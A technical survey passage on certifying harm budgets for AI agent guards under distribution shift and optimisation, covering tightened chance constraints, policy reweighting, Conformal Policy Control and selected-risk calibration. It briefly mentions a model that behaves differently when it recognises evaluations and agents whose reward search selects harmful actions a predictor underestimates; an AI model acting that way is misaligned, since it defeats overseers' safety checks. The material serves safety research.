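Labelled cases reflect the conditions under which they were collected. In the earlier example, 1% of the actions that a guard accepted were file shares with a 40% risk of harm, and the rest were routine actions with a 0.1% risk, so the overall harm rate was about 0.5%, half of the 1% budget. If file shares later make up 3% of accepted actions, the harm rate rises to 1.3%. The agent is then over budget even though the guard and the risk of each kind of action haven't changed, and the operator can't see this in the old labels.

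This change could come from the world, for example if the company takes on a client whose lawyers need documents every day. It could also come from the policy, if the operator installs an updated agent that sends files more often instead of summarising them. The operator knows far more about a change in policy, because the software can compute how likely each version of the agent is to take each action. Nobody can compute how requests will change next month, so for changes in the world the operator has to assume a limit on the size of the shift and prepare for the worst shift within that limit.

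### Tightened budgets

The reference distribution is the one that produced the labels. An ambiguity set contains every distribution that the operator thinks the agent might meet in use, usually all those within some distance of the reference. For several distance measures, the operator can keep the ordinary chance constraint on the reference distribution and replace the harm budget δ with a smaller one. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compare these smaller budgets, which they call perturbed risk levels.

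The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Harm is an event, so if the distance is at most d, the probability of harm can rise by at most d. To guarantee that the risk stays within a budget δ after the shift, the risk on the reference distribution must therefore be at most δ − d. If d is 1% or more, a 1% budget allows no risk of harm on the reference distribution.

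The density ratio compares the two distributions outcome by outcome. If no outcome becomes more than β times as likely as before, no event does either, so the probability of harm grows by at most a factor of β. To guarantee a risk of at most δ after the shift, the reference risk must be at most δ/β.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken over the new distribution. To find the tightened budget p for a divergence of at most θ, sort all outcomes into harm and no harm. Sorting can't increase the divergence, so in the worst case the whole divergence goes into making harm more likely. Then p is the value below δ that solves

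δ ln(δ/p) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − p)) = θ.

With a budget of 1% and a divergence of 0.01, p is about 0.16%.

| Harm budget | Total variation up to 0.5% | Density ratio up to 2 | KL divergence up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.05% | about one in 60 million |

The values in the KL column fall sharply because the divergence is an average. An outcome that happens 0.1% of the time in deployment adds little to that average, even if it was thousands of times rarer before the shift. A bound on the density ratio doesn't have this weakness, and it requires tightening every budget by the same factor.

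Allowing for distribution shift requires a tighter budget, which takes more labels to certify. Certifying a 1% budget at 95% confidence takes 299 harmless labels without shift, 598 with a density ratio of up to 2, and about 1,900 with a KL divergence of up to 0.01.

Distributionally robust constraints need wider safety margins. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) derive the margins for a planner with uncertain rewards. If the reference distribution is normal, keeping the probability of falling short of a target to 1% requires the mean to be 2.33 standard deviations above the target. Allowing the true distribution to differ from the reference by a KL divergence of up to 0.01 increases that to 2.95. Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, requires 9.95.

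Heinlein and colleagues tested the distances on 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they looked for the normal reference distribution with the smallest ambiguity set covering all 25. With the density ratio, the set had β = 2.05, and a 1% budget tightened to 0.49%. With the KL divergence or total variation, the 1% budget tightened to zero to the four decimal places they report. The density ratio gave the largest tightened budget whenever the original budget was below about 40%.

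This comparison makes the density ratio look somewhat better than it is. The ratio is finite only if the reference has the heaviest tail, so the best reference here had a standard deviation of 2.03, compared with about 1.6 for KL and total variation. Costs simulated from a wider distribution are more extreme, which uses up some of the larger budget.

The ratio is also a maximum over all outcomes, including ones that never happen in practice. For example, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 is at the edge of the ranges they used and looks much like their reference distribution. But the density ratio between the two peaks at about 20, for an outcome of about 29, which is 14 standard deviations from the mean. An operator could leave out such extreme outcomes and give their small total probability a separate share of the budget.

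The file-sharing example shows how the bounds compare when the shift is known. Raising the share of one kind of action from 1% to 3% gives a density ratio of 3, a total variation distance of 2% and a KL divergence of 0.013. The true harm rate after the shift is 1.3%. The density ratio gives an upper bound of 1.5%, the KL divergence 2.0% and total variation 2.5%. Even a KL divergence as small as 0.01 corresponds to an ordinary change in an agent's workload.

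### CVaR under a shift

For CVaR, the dual form gives the answer almost at once, because it already lets any outcome's probability grow by a factor of up to 1/α. Suppose the true distribution p satisfies p ≤ βp₀, where p₀ is the reference. Any permitted reweighting q then satisfies

q ≤ p/α ≤ βp₀/α = p₀/(α/β).

So every reweighting that counts towards the CVaR at tail share α in use also counts towards the CVaR at tail share α/β on the reference distribution. The first can't exceed the second:

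CVaR_α(C) in use ≤ CVaR_{α/β}(C) on the reference distribution.

Suppose an action costs 10 with probability 2% and nothing otherwise. Its 5% CVaR on the reference distribution is 4. If harm becomes twice as likely, the 5% CVaR rises to 8, which equals the 2.5% CVaR on the reference distribution. An operator who expects a density ratio of up to 2 can therefore keep the same limit and apply it to the average cost of the worst 2.5% of reference cases instead of the worst 5%.

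Doing this halves the number of tail cases available for the estimate. It also doubles the earlier bound on the effect of prediction errors, from e/α to βe/α, where e is the average error.

A bound on total variation distance limits the increase in CVaR only if costs have a known maximum B. A shift of distance d can move probability d from harmless outcomes to the worst one, which raises CVaR by up to dB/α, where α is the tail share. With a maximum cost of 1,000, a tail share of 5% and a distance of 0.5%, CVaR can rise by up to 100.

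None of these sets handles small changes in the amount of harm very well. If every leak exposes 101 records instead of 100, the two distributions have no harmful outcome in common, and the density ratio is infinite. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, describes it as the minimum, over all transport plans that turn one distribution into the other, of the total probability moved times the distance it moves. The distance between the two leak distributions is then small.

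A Wasserstein set can also contain distributions that give probability to outcomes nobody has observed. Wei notes that a KL set built around a finite sample, by contrast, contains only reweightings of the sampled outcomes, so it excludes every continuous distribution. For a Wasserstein set of radius w, the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint need the same allowances as they do for an average prediction error of w.

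Wei gives a formula for the radius as a function of the number of samples, for distributions with thin tails. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples in one dimension and about 1,000 times as many in ten. But this radius covers only sampling error. If the distribution has changed since the data were collected, the operator has to add the size of that change to the radius, and can't estimate it from the old data, however much there is.

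### Estimating the size of the shift

The main objection to all of these sets is that somebody has to supply d, β, θ or w. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) concede in *When Environments Shift* that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. A proof that harm stays below 1% for a density ratio of up to 2 gives no guarantee if the ratio turns out to be 10.

One reply is to treat the size of the shift as a setting that engineers tune by experience, as they do with safety margins in robust control. The guarantee then holds only if the actual shift stays within that setting, so it can't support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%. It is still useful because the operator can use it to decide which quantity to monitor and at what value to stop trusting the guard.

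Another option, which Rahaman and colleagues list first, is to measure the shift with a few labelled cases from the new conditions. This works for common prediction errors, but it is nearly circular for rare harm. A few dozen cases provide almost no evidence about whether the harm rate has gone from 0.5% to 1%, and an operator with 299 harmless new cases can certify the 1% budget directly, without measuring the shift.

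Part of the shift can sometimes be measured without labeling any actions as harmful or safe. The operator in the file-sharing example can count how many accepted actions are file shares. If file shares rise from 100 to 300 of the 10,000 actions accepted each day, the ratio for that type is 3. This assumes that the risk within each type stays the same. If attackers start planting instructions in documents that were previously safe to share, the risk would rise but the counts would not change. Counting types therefore gives only a lower bound on the shift.

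The operator can also use data from similar conditions. For example, a planner can estimate its error in medium traffic from data on light and heavy traffic. This seems reasonable when conditions change smoothly between the known extremes, but hard to justify outside them.

### Planning with generated calibration data

Rahaman and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a planner for a vehicle that moves among others. They assume that the surroundings vary with a quantity that the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility, which they call a nuisance parameter. Instead of one large margin for all conditions, the planner generates new calibration data for the conditions it currently observes:

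1. The engineers collect runs under several values of the nuisance parameter and record how far the other vehicles strayed from their predicted paths.
2. They train a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce such prediction errors for any value of the parameter.
3. In use, the vehicle measures the parameter and the model generates several hundred errors to match.
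4. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a region around each predicted path.
5. The planner widens each region by a margin for the difference between generated and real errors, then looks for a route that avoids all of them.

The fifth step again depends on the size of the shift, but the margin has to cover only the generator's error, which should be much smaller than the difference between, say, light and heavy traffic. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it either from a few real errors or from a bound that depends on how well the diffusion model predicts noise on held-out data. Both methods require some data from the current conditions or similar ones.

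The planner was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The nuisance parameter was the average sideways speed of those agents over a short initial period. The shift grew progressively larger across ten environments, and the diffusion model was trained on every second one. The regions were meant to contain the other agents' true paths in 90% of runs.

When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions, and generated data without the extra margin still led to some. With the margin, however it was estimated, the planner had almost no collisions and met the 90% target in all ten environments. Collisions were rarer when the vehicle could replan at every step, even with the regions that missed their target, because it could correct its course as the others moved. Each planning step took less than half a second when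 generating 500 to 1,000 errors, and about 42 milliseconds without generation.

This is good evidence for the method when conditions change smoothly along one observable dimension. Four of the five new environments lay between two that the model had trained on. A driver who brakes for no reason would not show up in the average sideways speed, and the generator would have no such behaviour to reproduce.

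Generated data also can't supply information about rare harm that the real data lacks. At a 10% budget, the planner needs an estimate of the error that one run in ten exceeds, and a generator can learn that from a modest number of runs. At 0.1%, the generator would have hardly any real examples of the tail it was generating, and a thousand synthetic samples would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Rahaman and colleagues don't address shifts that the vehicle itself causes, which they leave to future work.

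### Reweighting old data after a policy change

When the shift comes from a new policy, the operator can calculate much of what was guesswork before. Let π₀ be the old policy and π the new one, and let x be the situation in which the agent acts. The harm rate under the new policy is

E_π[C] = E_π₀[ (π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) · C ].

Each old case gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the update makes the agent share files 3% of the time instead of 1%, each labelled file share counts three times, and every other case counts about 0.98 times (0.97/0.99). The weighted harm rate is 1.3%, which is correct, and calculating it doesn't require running the new agent or labelling new actions.

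The conformal rule for setting a threshold has a weighted version too. For yes-or-no harm, the operator requires

(total weight of harmful accepted cases + w_max) / (total weight of all cases + w_max) ≤ δ,

where w_max is the largest weight that the next action could have. If all weights are 1, this is the earlier rule, which adds one harmful case to the count. The weights replace plain exchangeability, which no longer holds because the old cases and the new one come from different policies.

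Large weights make the data go less far. Suppose the new agent shares files half the time. Each labelled file share now has a weight of 50, and a sample of 1,000 old cases contains only about ten of them. For estimating an average, the sample is worth about as much as 40 cases from the new policy. The conformal rule also becomes harder to satisfy. With weights that average 1 and a maximum of 50, a 1% budget needs at least 4,950 labels even if none of the accepted cases is harmful, instead of 99. (If the old policy never took an action at all, there is no weight to compute.)

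Reweighting assumes that situations come from the same distribution as before and that an action has the same effect whichever policy chose it. It also assumes that the agent follows the same policy during data collection as in deployment, which would be false of a model that recognised evaluations and behaved differently in them.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

The weights give a risk estimate for any candidate policy, but deploying the most ambitious candidate whose estimate passes favours policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate. *Conformal Policy Control* instead builds the choice of policy into the calibration.

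The method starts from a safe policy π₀ whose true risk is within the target, such as an earlier deployment or a cautious default. The operator runs it, records which actions violated the constraint, and sets aside some of these records for calibration. Engineers then train a second policy π for performance, by any method.

Next, the method defines a range of policies between the two by capping the likelihood ratio:

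π_b(a | x) is proportional to min( π(a | x), b · π₀(a | x) ).

The cap b limits each action's probability to b times its probability under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the safe policy takes an action 0.1% of the time and the optimised one takes it 20% of the time, a cap of 10 limits it to 1% before rescaling. A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high one gives the optimised policy.

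The algorithm chooses b by starting with the lowest cap and raising it in small steps. At each cap, it computes the weighted harm rate of the calibration cases plus one new case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. It stops at the first cap whose rate exceeds the target and sets b to the previous cap.

The direction of the search matters because risk doesn't always rise with the cap. Suppose the safe policy takes a harmful action A 1% of the time and a harmless action B 0.5% of the time, while the optimised policy takes them 2% and 50% of the time. At a cap of 2, both probabilities double before rescaling, other actions become less common, and A makes up 3.9% of actions after rescaling. At a cap of 100, B makes up half of all actions and A falls back to 2%. A search that starts from the safe side with a target of 3% stops before it reaches the optimised policy,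 although that policy's risk of 2% would have been acceptable. However, starting from the safe side prevents one lucky result from sending the algorithm straight to a high cap, where the weights are largest and the estimate is least reliable.

The capped policy is simple to run, even for a language model with enormously many possible outputs. The software draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability b · π₀/π, or always if that value is more than 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example with a cap of 10, the acceptance probability would be 1% ÷ 20%, or 5%. For low caps, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept with a different probability.

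The theorem bounds the average loss, which for yes-or-no harm is the probability of a violation, by

δ + max(δ, 1 − δ) · ε.

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case is replaced by another. If ε is 0.05, the bound for a 60% target becomes 63%, which hardly matters, but the bound for a 1% target becomes about 6%. Keeping the bound for the 1% target below 2% would require ε to be about 0.01 or less. Stability is hardest to achieve when the budget is strict, because one harmful case then uses a large share of it.

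The guarantee also holds only on average and only for exact weights. After several rounds of updates, the calibration cases come from several policies, and the exact weights involve every possible ordering of the cases. In practice, the method treats the past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, and the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

One experiment imitated the design of proteins and other biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function scored them. Many sequences were infeasible, the equivalent of a protein that no cell could produce. The researchers obtained the safe policy by training the model on the successes of an earlier search. In each later round, they scored samples from the current policy and trained the model further on pairs of better and worse sequences.

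The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to over 80% without control but followed the chosen target with it, and scores still improved over time. Some controlled versions did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

That last result came from risk targets above 0.6, so the best-performing policies were allowed to fail more than 60% of the time. This is sensible when a failure wastes only one test, but it is more than 60 times the risk budget of the agent that sends emails and payments. A cap strict enough to meet that agent's budget might leave little of the optimised policy. A second experiment used a target of 20%. A program chose which examples to learn from next, and its preference for unfamiliar examples led it towards ones the researchers had declared off limits. The method kept violations at the target on all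 three datasets while prediction errors fell. The evidence that the cap controls risk is therefore decent for moderate targets, but a test at 1% or below would be more informative for safety.

### When other people react to the policy

Reweighting fails if the environment responds to the policy. When a self-driving car adopts a more assertive policy, pedestrians may walk differently, so the old records no longer describe their behavior. A better prediction of pedestrians leads to a new driving policy, which then makes the prediction out of date.

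Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the policy in small steps and paying for each step with a margin. The car keeps a safe radius around each pedestrian's predicted path. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe under any policy it might use. It then drives many times with the resulting plan while the software records how far pedestrians strayed from the prediction. The next radius is

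measured quantile + L · (size of the policy change).

The quantile is the distance within which pedestrians stayed in, say, 90% of runs, adjusted for the limited sample. L is the most a pedestrian's path can change per unit change in the car's controls.

The calculation is still circular because the size of the policy change depends on the new radius. The software can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the equation, but it must plan a route for each candidate. It can use a formula instead if the engineers know a number g, below 1, such that changing the radius by one metre shifts the pedestrians' paths by at most g metres. If the measured quantile q is below the current radius r, the new radius is (q + g·r)/(1 + g). For example, with a current radius of 2 metres, a quantile of 0.8 metres and g = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. This covers the quantile plus the shift of up to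 0.4 metres that reducing the radius by 0.8 metres can cause.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car and pedestrian with 1,000 runs per round. Their prediction deliberately ignored the pedestrian's movement away from the car. With the full rule, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and stayed there, the car's route improved, and the pedestrian stayed within the radius at least 90% of the time. When they recalibrated in each round but left out the term for the policy change, the pedestrian stayed within it almost none of the time in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the radius had settled. Radii that relied on calibration from a single earlier round also failed.

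A second test involved a small drone among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but there were no collisions under any of the rules compared, including those without the extra term. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and kept out of the way whatever the first drone did, so the shift was small. The method worked in this test with g = 0.6, although the proof that the radius converges requires g to be below one third.

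The guarantee is weaker over a long series of updates than for a single update. Each round has a 5% chance of an unlucky sample that makes the next radius too small. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one such round in 20 would be 64%. A strict budget would also need more driving. With the simple sample adjustment described earlier, a 1% budget would take about 15,000 runs in every round.

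L is the hardest part to justify because it has to bound how strongly any pedestrian could react, including one who panics. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow L to be estimated from data, but the proof needs a true upper bound. An engineer therefore still has to guess the size of the shift, but this is less of a problem than before because the engineer can keep the policy change small, and then even a high estimate of L adds little to the radius.

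Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the rule to teams of robots that affect one another. They count each mission as one calibration case because errors within a team are related. The operator can allow a few robots per mission to exceed their margins. If five robots track a target and one may exceed its margin, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. They also replace the simple sample adjustment with the exact one, which needs far fewer missions when the budget is small.

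If no new margin satisfies the condition, the robots return to the large margin they started with. The proof assumes that this margin is still safe, no matter how much the missions have changed since the first round.

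## Decisions chosen by optimising against the estimate

An agent can also undermine its own safety check within a single decision, by searching for the most rewarding action that passes. Some harmful actions pass because the predictor underestimates their harm, and since risky shortcuts often earn more reward, the search tends to end at one of these actions. The search can be done by a planner, a mathematical solver or a training process, including one that trains a language model against a cost model learned from human preferences.

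Suppose an agent can do a job in ten ways, each with a true risk of 2%, and a check rejects any way whose estimated risk exceeds the harm budget of 1%. For each way, the predictor independently returns 0.8% with probability 20% and 2.3% with probability 80%. These estimates average 2%, so the predictor has no bias. If the agent considered only one way, the check would stop it 80% of the time. With ten to choose from, at least one passes 89% of the time, and any that passes has twice the permitted risk.

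### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for estimates of value in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value.

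When a planner picks the lowest of three harm estimates, that estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. The average error grows to 1.5 standard deviations with ten options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. A planner that compares more options therefore needs a wider safety margin for the same predictor.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. But as the differences grow, the effect fades more slowly than the original paper reported, because Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation, described in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

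A harm limit only requires the agent to pick an option whose estimated harm is below the budget, not the one with the lowest estimate. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) covers this kind of choice, describing a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about similar options, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Suppose the true risks of similar actions are normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. An estimate of 0.8% should then move four-fifths of the way to 2%, giving 1.76%, so the action fails the 1% check. The correction depends on knowing how true risks are distributed, which is hard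 to learn for rare harms.

This adjustment turns an unbiased estimate, which is right on average for each action, into a calibrated one, which is right on average for each score. Calibration is enough if the agent accepts actions by score alone, but not if it also selects them for reward. Suppose 100 ways of doing a job share a risk score of 0.5%, but, as in the earlier file-sharing example, the true risk is 0.1% for 99 of them and 40% for the last, which skips a backup. The score is almost perfectly calibrated, but an agent that maximises speed will always skip the backup because that is the fastest way to do the job.

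### Exact coverage with any selected risk

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this kind of failure in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. They define selected risk as the probability, over the problems an optimiser might have to solve, that the decision it returns breaks the true constraint. They compare this with coverage, the share of random decisions for which a split conformal margin is large enough.

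In their construction, each decision is a point in a square with sides of length 1, where u is the distance from the left edge and v is the height. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, so the safe decisions lie on or below the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. The learned constraint leaves out u and requires only v ≤ 1, which every point in the square satisfies. Its error at each point is therefore u, which rises from 0 on the left edge to 1 on the right.

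With many random calibration points, the margin for 90% coverage is about 0.9. Adding it lowers the highest permitted v from 1 to 0.1. The margin is too small only where u is above 0.9, a strip with a tenth of the square's area, so it covers the promised 90% of random points.

Every objective in the construction rewards height and favours either left or right, so the optimiser always reaches one end of the ceiling. At the left end, u + v is 0.1 and the decision is safe, but at the right end it is 1.1, which violates the constraint. If 70% of problems favour the right, the selected risk is 70%, and changing that share can produce any risk from 0% to 100%.

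Asking for 99% coverage doesn't help. The ceiling drops to 0.01, but u + v at the right end is still 1.01.

Bias in the predictor doesn't cause this either. The best least-squares fit using only v predicts u + v − 1 as v − ½, and its errors average zero. The 90% margin is then 0.4, so the ceiling is again 0.1, with the same two ends.

The theorem rules out any general bound on selected risk that depends only on coverage. It doesn't show that the problem is common, because the construction relies on a predictor that omits a variable the objective depends on.

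### Tests on simulated plants and a water network

Thind and colleagues looked for the effect in three simulators: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant, which must produce enough of its product, and a model of Hanoi's water network, which must maintain pressure at every junction. In each one, they replaced the constraint with a trained model while a solver minimised a cost. They then used the simulator to check the solver's decision.

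Without a margin, the returned decisions violated the true constraint in 48.8% of problems on the reactor, 36.6% on the plant and 50.7% on the water network. With a conformal margin, the rates were 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. The same margins covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random inputs.

The change was small partly because the margins were often small, and slightly negative in two of the 15 runs. Thind and colleagues had trained these models to overestimate the constraint value at most points, so the models already covered about 90% of random inputs and calibration added little.

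A separate experiment, with different models and objectives, measured coverage directly. Across 30 runs, the margins covered 89.5% to 99.0% of random inputs. In 26 of those runs, they covered less than 90% of the decisions the optimiser returned, and the lowest coverage was 17%. A decision exactly on the learned boundary violates the true constraint if and only if the margin fails to cover it.

Thind and colleagues tested whether coverage fell because the models were worse near the boundary, where solvers tend to end up. They sampled random points that were as close to the boundary as the returned decisions. In almost every run where they could find such points, the margin's coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher for the random points than for the returned decisions. They also added a penalty that pulled the solver towards a point where the true constraint held comfortably. Coverage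 rose as they strengthened the penalty, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. These tests are strong evidence that the optimiser's choice caused the loss of coverage.

A stricter margin improved coverage but worsened the objective values. On the reactor, a 99% margin covered every returned decision for one type of model, with objective values 20% to 26% worse than with a 90% margin. For neural networks, coverage was still 3 to 23 percentage points below 99%.

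### Conformal mixed-integer constraint learning

The reactor test comes from *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025), which does offer a guarantee for returned decisions. Its method, C-MICL, trains one model to predict the outcome of a decision and another to predict the size of the first model's error. It puts an interval around each prediction, wider where the expected error is larger, and permits a decision only if the whole interval lies within the limit. A solver that handles both continuous and whole-number variables then searches the permitted decisions. Under the paper's theorem, each permitted decision satisfies the true constraint with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

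The theorem assumes conditional independence. Among truly safe decisions, and separately among unsafe ones, those that pass the learned constraint must be as likely as the rest to have an interval that contains the true outcome.

The method's calibration gives unsafe decisions in general a coverage of at least 90%, but this coverage can't hold for the unsafe decisions that pass. If an unsafe decision passes, its interval lies entirely within the limit while the true outcome lies outside it, so the interval can't contain the true outcome.

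Ovalle and colleagues state the independence assumption for truly safe decisions, where it is more plausible. But independence among safe decisions doesn't limit how many unsafe ones the solver returns. Suppose it returns 50 safe and 50 unsafe decisions, and the intervals contain the true value for 45 of the safe ones. Coverage for safe decisions is then 90%, as promised, even though half of all the decisions break the constraint.

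The C-MICL paper defends the assumption partly by arguing that something like it is necessary, because the calibration data determine which decisions the solver may choose and the ordinary conformal guarantee therefore no longer applies. This argument is convincing only when nobody can check the returned decisions, which is the situation C-MICL is meant for, since it requires no access to the true constraint. The paper also calls the assumption reasonable in its setting, but accepts that it could fail if the permitted region is biased towards places with poor coverage.

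They also report an experiment on 100 reactor problems with random costs. At least 90% of the returned decisions were truly feasible with each of four types of model, while the same models without conformal margins fell below 90%. In a second experiment, the solver chose food baskets from 25 commodities, subject to a learned limit on palatability, and C-MICL was the only method tested that reached 90% feasibility.

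To support the assumption, Ovalle and colleagues measured coverage on 1,000 fresh reactor cases and found 95.4% for feasible cases and 89.3% for infeasible ones. But these were ordinary test cases rather than decisions a solver had chosen, so the check doesn't address the dependence. The success rates on the decisions the solver returned are much better evidence.

Thind and colleagues found the opposite on the same reactor. Their lowest coverage, 17% to 46% over five runs, came from a neural network with a C-MICL-style margin, on costs drawn the same way as Ovalle and colleagues' costs. The two groups used different solvers and trained their own networks, which may explain the difference. An engineer with a new problem couldn't know which result to expect.

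### Why reweighting fails on the learned boundary

Weighted calibration seems a natural answer, because returned decisions are distributed differently from random ones. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, developed it for protein engineering, where a model trained on measured proteins helps to choose the next one to make. They call this setting feedback covariate shift, because the training data help determine which inputs the model is applied to next.

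Their weights are ratios of new to old probability density, like those used after a policy change. Since the design procedure depends on the data, they calculate each case's weight as if the procedure had learned from all the other cases plus the new one. The guarantee holds for any predictor and any finite sample.

It also requires that the design procedure never put probability on a set of inputs that has zero probability in the original data. A solver breaks this condition whenever it stops exactly on the learned boundary. In the unit square, every returned decision has height exactly 0.1, and a random point has zero probability of landing on that line. The ratio would have a zero denominator, and no weighting of random points can turn them into a sample from the line.

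Thind and colleagues prove this for learned constraints in general, if the prediction errors have a continuous distribution and any extra correction doesn't depend on the calibration sample. The required ratio doesn't exist even if only some of the returned decisions lie on the boundary. In one of their studies, 64% of the decisions on the reactor and 70% on the plant were within one part in a million of the boundary.

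A randomised policy can avoid the problem by giving up the exact optimum. *Conformal Policy Control* limits how much more likely the new policy can be than a safe policy to choose any action. If the safe policy chose uniformly from the square and the new policy could be at most ten times as likely to choose any point, the new policy would have to spread its decisions over at least a tenth of the square. A sample of 1,000 safe-policy decisions would contain about 100 from an area that size. Even if the new policy concentrated on the strip where the margin fails, the operator would already have labelled cases from there.

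### Validity domains

Engineers often try to prevent such failures by adding a constraint, called a validity domain, that keeps the optimiser close to the training data, where predictions should be better. The simplest is a box that keeps each variable between its lowest and highest values in the data. A convex hull is tighter, because it contains only weighted averages of training points. An isolation forest excludes points that a few random splits of the data would separate from the rest.

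Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, take the convex hull of decisions and outcomes together. The optimiser may choose a decision only if a single weighted average of observed cases matches the decision, its predicted outcome and its objective value. This can exclude an ordinary-looking decision whose predicted outcome is too good.

In the unit square, the training data fill the square, so a box or an ordinary hull would exclude almost nothing, and points next to the unsafe right end would remain available. The extended hull would exclude those points because the true outcomes u + v − 1 all lie on a sloping plane, and the prediction v − 1 at the right end is far below it. The separation is this clean only because the true constraint is linear and the observations have no noise.

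Zhu and Burer compared the domains in 37,800 experiments on seven standard test functions. The extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the chosen point than the ordinary hull in over 60% of cases. In a separate test with a learned constraint on ten variables, the ordinary hull reduced the median violation by 81% compared with the box, and the extended hull reduced it to zero. But the extended hull's optimal value was further from the true optimum than the box's.

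They also applied the domains to a model that sets avocado prices across the United States. When a $2 cap was the only limit on prices, the model predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million, although total revenue in a typical off-peak week had been $31.1 million. The box lowered the predicted profit to $39.5 million, the ordinary hull to $38.0 million and the extended hull to $32.5 million. Nobody tried the prices, so how much profit the tighter limits would give up is unknown. But the $45.8 million prediction looks like the optimiser's curse, because the optimiser had set prices at the cap in seven of the eight regions, far from most of the data.

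A validity domain can reduce errors, but it doesn't bound the probability of a violation at the returned decision.

### Selected-risk calibration

Thind and colleagues get such a bound by treating a whole problem as one calibration case. Returned decisions don't resemble random decisions, but the decisions returned for sample problems do resemble those returned for future problems of the same kind. The procedure has five steps:

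1. The engineers choose several shapes for the margin. One shape is constant, another follows a learned estimate of the local error, and the rest are mixtures of the two.
2. They adjust the size of each margin on 100 sample problems until all the shapes sacrifice the same amount of objective value.
3. They solve 300 new problems with each shape, check every returned decision in the simulator, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
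4. They fix that margin and solve another 300 new problems with it.
5. They certify the margin for a 12% risk target if at most 19 of these 300 decisions violate the true constraint.

Nineteen violations out of 300 is only 6.3%. The rule is strict because the study tested 40 margins and required 95% confidence that no certified margin would exceed the target. A margin tested alone could have had up to 26 violations and still been certified. The guarantee holds for any predictor and any shape of margin. It also covers solver failures, because a run that finds no feasible decision counts as a violation.

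The procedure certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues tested 22 of those on 200 further problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5%, below the 12% target. Eight rejected margins given the same test had rates between 13% and 20%. Repeating the certification of all 40 margins on new problems changed only one decision.

The test separated good margins from bad ones more clearly here than it would in general, because none of the tested margins had a true violation rate just below the target. A margin with a true violation rate of 8%, for example, would meet the target but pass the test only about one time in six.

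In a separate experiment, Thind and colleagues compared ways of correcting the learned constraint, without the certification step. They fitted a correction to the errors at returned decisions and at other points near the boundary. They then tuned each method to give up as much objective value as C-MICL does at its published setting. The table shows the share of returned decisions that violated the true constraint.

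| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to errors at returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, refitted with the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Five models that vote | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Box around the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

Across all methods and levels of sacrifice in objective value, the fitted correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. Results from the refitted version of C-MICL suggest that extra data explains much of the improvement on the reactor, but not on the other two problems. With a quarter of the sacrifice in objective value, even the fitted correction had violation rates of 42%, 18% and 35%.

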